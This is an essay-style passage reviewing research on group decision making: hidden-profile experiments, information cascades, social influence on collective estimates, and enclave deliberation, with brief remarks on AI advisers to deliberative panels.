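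Some conclusions that once counted as extreme now look plainly correct. A panel in the 1960s that settled midway between segregation and equal rights would have scored as moderate but would have been wrong. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) cites the civil rights movement of that decade as one that drew strength from shared outrage, and describes close-knit groups as polarizing "sometimes for better and sometimes for worse". Sunstein adds that mixed groups tend to give the least weight to members of low status, who may need to talk among themselves before anyone else will hear their case.

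## Why do groups overlook what only a few members know?

The committee with five separate tests could justify its 88% confidence only because all five members reported their results. Members of real groups often share less of what they know. In experiments, they are more likely to bring up facts that everyone in the group already knows than facts only one member knows. The group may then choose a worse option even though its members together have enough information to find the best one.

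Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when the facts favouring the best option are scattered among the group's members, so that most of them start out preferring another option.

### Three people and ten facts

Suppose three people must choose between options A and B. A has six merits and B has four, all equally important, and neither has any drawbacks. Everyone knows all four merits of B. Each person also knows two merits of A that the other two don't. Before they talk, each person therefore knows four merits of B and only two of A, and prefers B. If they shared everything they knew, they would all see A's six merits and choose A.

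Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed a biased sampling model to explain why this exchange often fails to happen. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that several people know has several chances of coming up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, a fact that n people know comes up with probability

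1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Stasser and Titus described this in words, and Lightle, Kagel and Arkes later used the formula for groups of four in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*. If p, the probability that a person mentions a given fact they know, is 0.3, then each merit of B, known to all three people, has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, of coming up, compared with 0.30 for each merit of A, known to only one of them.

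| | Merits of A | Merits of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each member knows before the discussion | 2 | 4 |
| The whole group knows | 6 | 4 |
| Come up in the discussion, on average | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Each member knows afterwards, on average | 3.2 | 4 |

Even after the discussion, the average member knows more in favour of B than of A. To prefer A, a member would have to hear at least three of the four merits of A that the others know, and the chance of that is about 8%. The group can fail in this way even if everyone is honest and open-minded.

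Groups do better when members say more of what they know. Once p, the chance that a member mentions a given fact they know, is above about 0.63, the discussion will on average include more merits of A than of B. Adding people who know only the common facts tilts the discussion further toward those facts. In a group of ten with p at 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up 97% of the time, while a fact that only one person knows still comes up 30% of the time.

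In the model, people are also more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, because they remember those facts more easily and because others expect them to argue for their choice. Since all three people prefer B, this makes the merits of A even less likely to come up.

In a hidden profile, the arguments that members have not yet heard oppose the side they lean toward, so sharing them would make the group change its mind. This is the reverse of the situation in persuasive arguments theory.

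### How often groups fail

Stasser and Titus tested the model on 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight positive, four neutral and four negative features, according to ratings by other students. Each rival had four positive, eight neutral and four negative features. When every member had read about all the features, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In the other groups, each member had read about all four of the best candidate's negative features but only two of the eight positive ones. Only 7 of these 38 groups (18%) chose the best candidate.

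All seven successful groups included at least two members who had preferred the best candidate from the start, so discussion probably did not uncover that candidate's merits. In groups whose members' individual information favoured one particular rival, the share who preferred that rival rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it, even though the group's pooled information did not support that choice. The researchers had told members that others might have different information.

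Other researchers have often replicated the result. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

The evidence is less clear on how much of this failure comes from what groups talk about. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 23 studies in *Information Sharing and Team Performance* and found a correlation of 0.69 between whether everyone knew a fact and how much time the group spent on it. A correlation of zero would mean that groups spent equal time on facts everyone knew and facts only some members knew. Another meta-analysis, of 45 effects from 20 publications, also found that groups favour facts everyone knows, but less than its authors had expected. The bias was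 smaller in hidden profiles than in tasks where all the options were equally attractive.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) suggests that hearing the facts is not enough. In its experiment, groups of three students chose one of four applicants for an airline pilot job. The best applicant had seven merits and three drawbacks, while each rival had four merits and six drawbacks. Before the discussion, each student knew three merits and three drawbacks of the best applicant, but four merits and only two drawbacks of each rival.

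The groups mentioned 79% of the facts that everyone knew and 55% of those that one person knew. At these rates, by the end of the discussion the average member would have read or heard roughly five merits and three drawbacks of the best applicant, and roughly four merits and four drawbacks of each rival. That should have been enough to choose correctly, but about two thirds of the groups chose someone else. The rates are averages over all applicants and groups, and some groups mentioned far fewer facts. Still, the sampling model probably explains only part of the failure.

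### Forgetting, and mistakes nobody can correct

Members of the early groups may have overlooked information because they wanted different things from a candidate or had little reason to try hard. Lightle and colleagues addressed both problems by paying students according to the candidate their group chose. Every member earned $1 for each positive feature and lost 50 cents for each negative one. When students could bring their information sheets to the discussion, all 12 groups found the best candidate. When they had to rely on memory, only 2 of 18 did, which is worse than guessing among three candidates.

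The students who relied on memory could recall only about a third of what they had read. Lightle and colleagues calculated that in a typical round, a group's members would need to recall at least 58% to have an even chance of success. They therefore ran a second experiment with 7 features per candidate instead of 16. Students now recalled 85% of their information correctly, and groups that pooled everything they remembered should have succeeded 78% of the time, but only 35% of groups succeeded. That was still much better than the students' private choices, about 5% of which were correct.

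Lightle and colleagues attribute much of the remaining failure to false memories. Students misremembered about 13% of their information, for example by recalling a positive feature as negative. If a student misremembered a fact that all four members had read, the others could correct it, and groups caught 88% of these mistakes. But nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had read. In a hidden profile, the common facts favour a worse candidate, so the corrections mostly help that candidate. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they had corrected both kinds of mistake equally often.

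They conclude that these failures come mainly from the structure of the problem, not from poor discussion. That may not hold for ordinary meetings, because their groups had a checklist of every feature, which reminded members to ask about facts that might otherwise never have come up. The discussions with information sheets also came after three rounds of practice, and that experiment had only 24 students. Even so, the contrast between 12 out of 12 and 2 out of 18 is strong evidence that memory matters.

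### Choosing first and discussing later

Members often begin by saying which option they prefer. If they find that they agree, they may see little reason to discuss the facts. One group in the pilot experiment chose an applicant without mentioning a single fact about any of the applicants. In the study by Stasser and Titus, 31 groups began with a majority for one candidate, and 30 of them chose that candidate.

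Even when a member shares a fact the others lack, it may not change anyone's mind. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* notes that people often stick to a mistaken first preference even when they receive the missing facts without any group discussion. People in that study chose better when they listed all the facts and organized them by option. The problem therefore comes partly from individuals, who judge new information by whether it fits a choice they have already made.

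Groups also give more credit to facts that a second person can confirm. When one member mentions a fact that others were given, they can say that they read it too. No one else can confirm a fact that only one member knows, and Lightle and colleagues cite research suggesting that groups are less likely to accept such a fact or include it in a written report.

It is reasonable to be somewhat cautious about a fact that only one member reports, since that person may have misremembered it. But in the second experiment by Lightle and colleagues, about 87% of what students wrote down was correct, so a fact that one person reported deserved only a little less weight than one that four people confirmed.

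### When the person who knows says little

A member may also keep quiet about a fact because it contradicts what everyone else seems to think. This is a particular problem in a hidden profile, where the facts that only one person knows go against the common view.

A member's silence harms a group more when that member knows something the others do not. Suppose one of the three people choosing between A and B is reserved, and mentions each fact with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. The chance that a merit of B known to all three comes up falls only from 66% to 56%, because the other two can still mention it. The chance for a merit of A that only the reserved person knows falls from 30% to 10%.

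Who speaks less depends partly on the rules. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) randomly assigned people to groups of five containing zero to five women. Each group discussed how to redistribute money its members would later earn, and decided either by majority vote or unanimously. Overall, women spoke less than men and were seen as less influential. The gap disappeared in groups with many women that decided by majority, and in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously.

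Karpowitz and colleagues argue that requiring unanimity protects whichever sex is in the minority, because the group needs everyone's agreement. This brings women closer to equality with men when there are few women, but widens the gap when there are few men, because the men then speak even more than their share. Under majority rule, women gain from greater numbers.

Interruptions seem to be part of the reason. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when a group had few women and decided by majority rule, the women received more negative interruptions than positive ones. Both they and others then saw them as less influential. Positive interruptions outnumbered negative ones when the group had many women or had to decide unanimously.

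The researchers measured talk and influence, so neither result shows that the groups missed important facts. The risk of missing them is greatest when the people who speak least also have experiences that others lack.

Online discussion may reduce the gap. *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 1,600 people in 275 text-chat discussions. Participants could not interrupt one another, and a trained moderator encouraged everyone to contribute. Men and women participated about equally, but non-white participants and the oldest participants contributed less, though most of the differences were small. The study did not assign people to groups at random, and many participants were students, so it is hard to tell how much the format itself helped.

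Even people who speak up may not be believed. Myers (2012), in *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation*, argues that people's ability to share information depends on whether most of the group shares their interest in the outcome. For example, a tenant on a housing panel made up mostly of landlords might truthfully report that repairs take months. The landlords know the tenant would gain from stricter rules, so they may discount the report even if none of them has better information.

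### Disagreement and other remedies

Disagreement before the discussion is among the most promising remedies. Stasser and Titus expected it to help. To create it in some groups, they gave half the members information that favoured one rival to the best candidate, and the other half information that favoured a different rival. These groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose information favoured a single rival. However, the information only partly produced the intended disagreement.

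Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a more direct method. They asked each student which pilot to hire, then formed groups with the mix of preferences they needed.

| Preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best applicant |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
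| All members had full information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer, but the 26% success rate in those groups is only about as good as picking one of the four applicants at random. Groups with one right member succeeded 62% of the time. They would have been right only a third of the time if they had adopted the choice of a random member, which suggests that the right member often persuaded the others.

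Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. The disagreeing groups also repeated facts more often, and a smaller share of what they repeated was common facts or facts that supported the speaker's own preference. The fuller discussion seemed to matter more than this better balance. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

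The difference between 7% and 26% calls for some caution because it was only just statistically significant. Few students preferred the best applicant at the start, so the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random, and the students who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. All groups also knew that one applicant was clearly the best, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

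Organizers can also ask someone to argue against the group's favourite option (devil's advocacy). According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the facts favouring the best option are more deeply hidden. An assigned critic also has no special knowledge of the missing facts, unlike a real dissenter, who may disagree because of them.

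Members' beliefs about the task also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery and then met to identify the culprit. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, and others believed they could only make a judgment. When the crucial clues were scattered among the members, 67% of the groups that expected a solution found the culprit, compared with 35% of the others. The groups that expected a solution also spent more of their discussion on the crucial clues.

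Groups can also make sure that at least two members know each important fact. In the sampling model with p at 0.3, a second person who knows a fact raises its chance of coming up from 30% to 51%. That person can also correct a mistake, which is one reason Lightle and colleagues recommend some duplication. Letting people keep their notes is even simpler, and it worked in every group that tried it in the Lightle experiment.

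Groups may also use scattered knowledge better if members know one another. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups of strangers were best at identifying a suspect when everyone had the same clues. When the crucial clues were scattered, groups in which at least two members knew each other did better. Strangers tended to combine their opinions, while people who knew one another pooled their information. Most mini-publics bring together strangers, so they may be at a disadvantage when knowledge is scattered.

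### Questions without a best candidate

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that lessons from hidden profiles apply to group decisions in general. However, the experiments they review have a best answer that the researchers know in advance. Stasser and Titus said that by "best" they meant only that the group's total information favoured a candidate, not that the choice was correct.

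Moral and political questions can rarely be settled by counting the facts that favor each option. Two people who know the same facts about assisted dying may still disagree, because one cares more about personal choice and the other about protecting vulnerable patients. A group that learns every relevant fact and still prefers the option with fewer facts in its favor has not necessarily made a mistake. But if it never learns those facts, its choice may be further from what its members would think after full consideration.

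If anything, groups may neglect scattered facts more often on questions that call for a judgment. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that the correlation between common knowledge and discussion time was 0.86 for such tasks, compared with 0.62 for tasks with a provable answer, though the 0.86 comes from only four studies. In the murder mystery, groups that thought they were making a judgment also paid less attention to the crucial clues.

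Members of political groups also often want different things, unlike members of laboratory groups. In *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, Myers (2018) found no sign that groups relied too heavily on facts that members already shared in two experiments where their interests partly conflicted. People with something to lose may have a stronger reason to bring up facts that others would leave out. But others may not believe them, as might happen to the tenant on the housing panel. Conflict could therefore bring more facts into a discussion without giving them much influence on the result.

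The experiments also cannot show how often real decisions are hidden profiles. Researchers scatter the facts that favour the best option so that leaving them out does as much harm as possible. If the scattered facts had favoured the same option as the facts everyone knew, the groups could have ignored many of them and still chosen well.

On public questions, groups are most likely to overlook knowledge that comes from personal experience. On a panel about bus services, the only member who uses a wheelchair may also be the only one who knows that drivers often fail to lower the ramp. Organizers can put bus statistics in the briefing materials, but they may not know about the ramps. If the wheelchair user says nothing, the panel will probably keep the view it started with. A panel whose AI adviser mentioned the ramps might reach a different conclusion. That would not be steering, which means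 moving a group toward the adviser's favoured answer by something other than good reasons and accurate information.

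## How can a group be carried along by its first speakers?

A group can also fail to use what its members know because of the order in which they speak. Suppose nine committee members each test the same well, and seven of the tests suggest that it is contaminated. If the two members with negative tests vote first, aloud, the other seven may reasonably follow them, and the committee may unanimously declare the well clean. Group polarization would have pushed the committee the other way, because most members privately leaned toward believing the well was contaminated.

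A group can be carried along by its first speakers when later speakers follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch worked out when cascades start and how often they lead to the wrong choice.

### One speaker at a time

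Suppose the well is contaminated, but before testing it the members think the odds are even. Each member's test is right two times in three. They vote aloud in turn, and everyone wants to vote correctly. Each member hears the earlier votes but not the test results behind them.

Ann votes first and follows her test. Bob can tell from her vote what her test showed. If his own test agrees with hers, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.

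Suppose Ann and Bob have both voted "contaminated", and it is Carol's turn. Ann's vote is as strong evidence as a positive test, so it makes the odds of contamination 2 to 1. Bob's vote is weaker evidence, because he may have had a negative test and tossed a coin. He would vote this way five times in six if the well were contaminated and four times in six if it were clean, so his vote multiplies the odds by only 1.25. Before looking at her own test, Carol should put the odds at 2.5 to 1. A negative test would halve them to 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56%, so she votes "contaminated" whatever her test shows.

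Dan, who votes fourth, knows that Carol would have voted the same way with either result, so he learns nothing from her vote. He faces the same odds she did and also follows. So does the hundredth member, who has heard 99 votes but has learned no more from them than Carol learned from two. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their votes would have cancelled out, and Carol would have been in the same position as Ann.

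A correct cascade starts with Carol if Ann's and Bob's tests are both right, or if only Ann's is right and Bob's coin favours her view. The probability of this is 5/9, or 0.56. A wrong cascade starts with probability 0.22, and with probability 0.22 no cascade has started yet. Every later pair of voters faces the same chances until a cascade begins, so in the long run 29% of committees settle on the wrong answer. In general, if each test is right with probability p, the probability of a correct cascade is

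p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

The committee would do much better if its members voted privately.

| How the committee decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 33% |
| Nine members vote aloud in turn | 29% |
| Three members vote privately, majority wins | 26% |
| Nine members vote privately, majority wins | 14% |

Nine people who vote in turn do slightly worse than three who vote privately, even though none of the nine reasons badly. Carol makes the best use of what she knows, but nobody after her can tell from her vote what her test result was.

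### How firm is a cascade?

In the model, a cascade is easy to break, however long it has lasted. If someone publicly announces a single negative test after a hundred votes for contamination, the odds of contamination drop from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1. The next member who also has a negative test will vote "clean".

Cascades would be much harder to break among the credulous learners Glaeser and Sunstein describe. Someone who mistook eight copied votes for eight separate positive tests would put the odds of contamination at 256 to 1, and one negative test would lower them only to 128 to 1.

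A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call such people fashion leaders. If Ann's test is right 70% of the time and everyone knows it, Bob and all the others should follow her even when their own tests disagree. The committee then relies entirely on Ann's test and is wrong 30% of the time instead of 29%. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones.

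Cascades also depend on people revealing little. If Ann said she was 67% confident, Bob would say 80% after a positive test or 50% after a negative one, and Carol could work out both of their test results. Cascades do not form in most models where people can choose from a continuous range of answers. Members of a deliberating group can also explain their reasons. The model therefore fits a show of hands, or an opening round in which members only name their preferred option, better than it fits a full discussion.

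### Following without believing

People may also go along with earlier speakers they privately disagree with, to seem competent or avoid disapproval. This is called a reputational cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch cite a model in which a manager copies another manager's decision in order to look capable.

A secret ballot can help tell the two kinds of cascade apart. Carol would still vote "contaminated" in an informational cascade, because she thinks contamination is more likely than not, but she would vote the other way if she had only been protecting her reputation. Members could reveal an informational cascade by privately reporting their confidence, since those with negative tests would be 56% confident of contamination and those with positive tests 83%.

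One more public test can end an informational cascade, but Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that small shocks do not usually break conformity enforced by punishing dissent.

People in real meetings probably follow earlier speakers both to be right and to fit in. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, observed substantial cascades in an experiment that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. Such rewards give people a reason to follow a majority even when they are sure it is wrong.

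### Do people really ignore their own evidence?

In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory experiment. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, and its colour indicated the correct urn two times in three. Participants then guessed aloud in turn which urn it was, and earned money if they were right. When the early guesses clearly favoured one urn, later participants usually followed them even if their own draw suggested the other, and some groups settled on the wrong urn.

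Later experiments suggest that people follow others less readily than the model predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. Someone maximizing their earnings would do so whenever the odds were above even. When following others paid more, most participants did not do it.

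Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, confirmed that people favor their own signal too much, but found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of participants' signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it in advance. Using the true values and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, they found that people followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with the 44% Weizsäcker had reported. When their own signal was the better guide, people followed it 92% of the time. The average participant began to follow others once the probability that their own signal was wrong reached about 61%, or odds of roughly 1.6 to 1.

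If Carol's test is negative, the odds are only 1.25 to 1 that it is wrong, so the average participant in her place would not follow Ann and Bob. This stubbornness can help the group. If members always trusted their own test when the evidence was balanced, instead of tossing a coin, two matching votes would provide as much evidence as two tests, and 20% of cascades would be wrong instead of 29%.

These results are compatible with Glaeser and Sunstein's account of credulity, because someone can give too little weight to one independent opinion and still give too much to ten copied ones. The experiments could not reveal the second error, since participants knew that everyone had a separate signal and so had no shared source to overlook.

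### Rerunning history

We normally see only one outcome of a social process, so it is hard to know whether a different start would have changed it. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this by running the same process several times in parallel. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some participants chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" that began identically and developed separately, and they could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

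A song's popularity varied more between these worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. The variation grew when the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The songs that people liked best when they chose alone still rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, researchers showed people a false ranking that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversed ranking did not become real for the market as a whole.

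In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same method to study political opinions. In their first experiment, 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans gave their views on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as whether robots should act as lawyers. The researchers randomly divided the participants among ten worlds. In eight, they could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far, but not by how much. In the other two, they answered without this information.

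The parties swapped sides between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues, with Democrats agreeing more than Republicans in at least one world and less in at least one other. For example, a Democratic majority supported a statement about student character in one world and Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the parties took the opposite sides. The difference between the parties among the first ten people to answer predicted the difference among everyone who followed (correlation 0.67). The parties' views in the worlds without influence predicted it much less well (correlation 0.18, though the paper gives 0.43 elsewhere).

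The design encouraged people to follow their party. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which few people had firm opinions, displayed statements in the leading party's colour, and asked for answers "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". In a second experiment, 2,310 people first had to pick an explanation for their party's position and then predict which party would agree more, which drew their attention to the issue itself. The first ten answers now predicted later ones less well (0.42) than views in the worlds without influence did (0.69).

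Neither the song experiments nor the political ones involved discussion. Discussion might have increased the pressure to conform, as Macy and colleagues expect, but it might also have given people reasons to resist that pressure.

### When does an early lead last?

In several experiments where the cascade model predicts that a wrong majority will persist, groups have tended to correct themselves. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, use two quantities to explain why early leads last in some experiments and not in others. The first, d, is how much more often people choose the better-liked option when both are equally popular. The second, M, is how much an option's chance of being chosen jumps when its share of earlier choices goes from just under half to just over half. The less-liked option can keep a lead if M is larger than d.

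Suppose people choose the better-liked of two equally popular options 55% of the time and the other 45%, so d is 0.1. If the jump M is 0.2, the less-liked option gains half of it, or 10 percentage points, when it moves slightly ahead, and people then choose it 55% of the time. Its lead can therefore last, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues calculate that this would happen in at least 13% of worlds. If people instead split 65% to 35% when the options were equally popular, the less-liked option would reach only 45% after moving slightly ahead and would soon lose its lead.

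They tested this on 57 questions from three earlier experiments. The less-liked option finished ahead in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, but on only 5 of the 26 where it was not. The other two questions lacked enough data. Because they mostly used the same answers to estimate M and d and to test the rule, the result is better as an explanation of these cases than as proof that the rule can predict new ones.

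Early leads lasted on 19 of the 20 political issues studied by Macy and colleagues. They never lasted on seven questions that were mostly about taste, such as which of two artworks people preferred. This held even when researchers gave the less-liked option a false lead of about 110 votes to 10 and then asked 3,500 people. On trivia questions, the majority influenced people more in geometry, which requires expertise, than in visual puzzles, which people could judge for themselves. A group is therefore most likely to follow its first speakers when its members have little basis for judging the options themselves and the options seem about equally good.

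### Does hearing others make estimates worse?

Groups also estimate quantities, such as a city's population or the cost of a project. The average of many independent guesses is often very accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students factual questions and let some of them see other people's estimates before revising their own. The estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that this convergence can be misleading if most people err in the same direction, because the group seems to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

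The members of a group can become more accurate even when the group's average does not. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 70, 110 and 150. Their average is 110, and their individual errors average 30. If each moves halfway toward the group's average, their guesses become 90, 110 and 130. The average is still 110, but the individual errors now average about 17. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an improvement of this kind among people who estimated proportions in groups of six over three rounds, seeing one another's answers between rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a 100-point scale.

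The group's average can improve too if the people furthest from the truth move the most. If the person at 70 moves to 80 and the person at 150 moves to 120, the average falls from 110 to about 103. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found this pattern in 2017 in networks where everyone had equal influence. People with more accurate estimates revised them less, so the group moved toward the truth. In networks where one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved toward that person's estimate, and the result depended on how accurate that estimate was.

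In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found that face-to-face debate can help as well. Thousands of people at a live event answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of as few as four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Unlike the committee members in the cascade model, these participants formed their own estimates first and could give reasons. The groups also worked separately, so one group's mistake did not spread to the others.

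A group can sometimes do better when some members have more influence than others. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends on how concentrated it is in a few people and how the first estimates are distributed. For instance, if a few wild guesses pull the average far from the truth, a group may do better to follow one prominent member, whose estimate is probably closer.

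Lorenz's result and the more favourable ones are therefore compatible. Exchange tends to improve a group's average when better-informed people keep to their answers and no poorly informed person dominates. When everyone shifts by a similar amount, or most people share the same bias, it mainly produces agreement. These studies all used questions with known answers, so they cannot show whether exchange improves judgments about values.

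### One body is one draw

An unassisted body that reaches a wrong or unusual conclusion may have been unlucky in its first speakers. In the cascade model, 29% of committees settle on the wrong answer, so two identical committees with no adviser will reach opposite conclusions about 41% of the time. In the first experiment by Macy and colleagues, when any two of the eight worlds with influence were compared on a single issue, the leading party differed 49% of the time. If one of two such bodies had used an AI adviser, observers could easily credit or blame the adviser for a difference that came from the first few speakers.

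This kind of chance matters less when members already know a lot. If each committee member's test were right nine times in ten, only 6% of cascades would be wrong, and two committees would disagree about 11% of the time. An unassisted body is therefore a steadier baseline on questions its members know well than on unfamiliar ones. Chance also sends some bodies one way and some the other, so it is unlikely to explain a gap that runs in the same direction across many separate pairs of bodies.

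Adding members to a single body does not solve the problem. Each world in that experiment had about 230 people, and the first ten people's answers still predicted how the rest would answer. A body is less exposed to this kind of luck if it divides into small groups that reach their own conclusions before hearing one another, because each group starts with different speakers.

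## Do groups of like-minded people always drift?

Enclave deliberation is discussion among people who already hold similar views or share a social position. If discussion amplifies a group's lean, the effect should be clearest in enclaves, because their members hear few opposing arguments and meet little disapproval for taking a more extreme position.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who was probably the first to use the term, thought a just society needs enclaves. In 1994 she called for "enclaves of protected discourse and action". On this view, people with little power need a friendly place to work out what they think, as well as wider and more hostile settings to test it.

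Sunstein, the best-known critic of enclaves, warns that like-minded people may become more extreme, confirm one another's factual mistakes and grow more distrustful of outsiders. But he grants that some ideas would never develop without some isolation, and that a society with many enclaves may hear a wider range of arguments even if each enclave hears a narrow one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risk is and whether organizers can reduce it.

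### What people gain from talking among themselves

Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, point out that members of an enclave may share an opinion, a situation or an identity, and that these do not always go together. Immigration lawyers, for example, are in a similar situation to one another when the subject is immigration, but they may disagree about it. Mexican Americans may feel that they share an identity while differing in their opinions and circumstances.

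People in the same situation can pool knowledge that a mixed group would miss. On the panel about bus services, a lone wheelchair user might blame one careless driver for not lowering the ramp. If several wheelchair users met beforehand, they could find out that this happens all over the city, and then back one another up in front of the full panel.

Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond studied an enclave of this kind in 2006. More than 40 local governments in Silicon Valley were planning a wireless internet network, and 12 residents met over three weekends to advise on it. Every member belonged to a group that often lacked broadband at home, such as people on low incomes, older people and disabled people. They read a briefing paper, questioned 11 experts at a public hearing and agreed on ten pages of recommendations.

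The members learned a lot. Before the meetings, none of them knew how the United States ranked among developed countries for broadband subscriptions, but a month afterwards three quarters did. Fifteen similar people who did not deliberate hardly improved. Members also felt somewhat better qualified to take part in local politics and were less inclined to think that most people are too selfish to agree on a common good. Most other attitudes, including trust in local government, stayed the same.

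They also became more aware of their disagreements. After the first weekend, many could not name a disagreement, but after the third, all 12 could. They argued at length over free internet access for poor households, because some feared that a free service would be worse. In the end they recommended a free or discounted service with the same speed, privacy and security as the full-price one.

This was a single panel of 12 people, and much of the evidence comes from their own reports of the discussion. It shows that members of an enclave can keep disagreeing, at least when they hear from outside experts and have a facilitator. But there was no mixed panel on the same subject, so it cannot show that these people learned more or spoke more freely than they would have in a mixed panel.

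Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017), in *Talking with like-minded people*, made that comparison using a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned 207 people to like-minded or mixed groups. People with more resources tended to be more active in both kinds of group, but people with fewer resources felt more equal in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. The benefit therefore seems to lie more in how the discussion felt than in who talked. It might be larger in the enclaves Mansbridge had in mind, because their members share a lack of power, while members of the Finnish enclaves shared only an opinion about immigration.

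### An experiment on immigration

The Finnish researchers ran that experiment in the Turku region in spring 2012, mainly to find out whether like-minded groups polarize even with the usual safeguards of a mini-public. They first asked a random sample of adults 14 questions about immigration and scored each person from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most permissive). They counted people below 6.7 as opponents of immigration and people above 8.3 as supporters, and left out those in between.

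Within each camp, the researchers randomly assigned people to a like-minded group, a mixed group or a control group that only filled in surveys. In the end, 42 opponents met in five like-minded groups and 77 supporters met in ten. Another 88 people met in 11 mixed groups, each with four opponents and four supporters.

All participants heard the same briefing, which covered subjects such as residence permits and the number of immigrants but left out crime and unemployment. The groups then talked for a little over three hours. A trained moderator read out rules about respecting other opinions, giving reasons for one's own and staying open to other points of view. The moderator then intervened mainly when someone dominated the discussion or withdrew from it. The groups did not have to reach a decision, and the researchers did not tell members whether their group was like-minded or mixed.

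Opponents in mixed groups became much more permissive, moving from 4.33 to 6.12. Opponents in like-minded groups also became more permissive, by 0.67 points, although a law of group polarization would predict the opposite. Four of their five groups moved this way. Only the supporters in like-minded groups polarized, and only slightly. Those with moderate views became more permissive, while those with the most permissive views stayed where they were.

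| | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of immigration | +0.67 | +1.79 | +0.49 |
| Supporters of immigration | slight rise | no significant change | −0.51 |

By the end of the day, 14 of the 44 opponents in mixed groups and 6 of the 42 in like-minded groups had crossed to the permissive side of the scale. No supporter crossed the other way.

Like-minded groups also learned as much as mixed ones. Across all participants, the share of correct answers about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, mostly through gains on questions the briefing had covered. This counts against Sunstein's warning that enclaves entrench factual mistakes. Among supporters in like-minded groups, only those who had learned little became more extreme, which might mean learning protects against polarization. But this was the only significant difference in several comparisons between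 people who learned and those who did not, so it could be due to chance.

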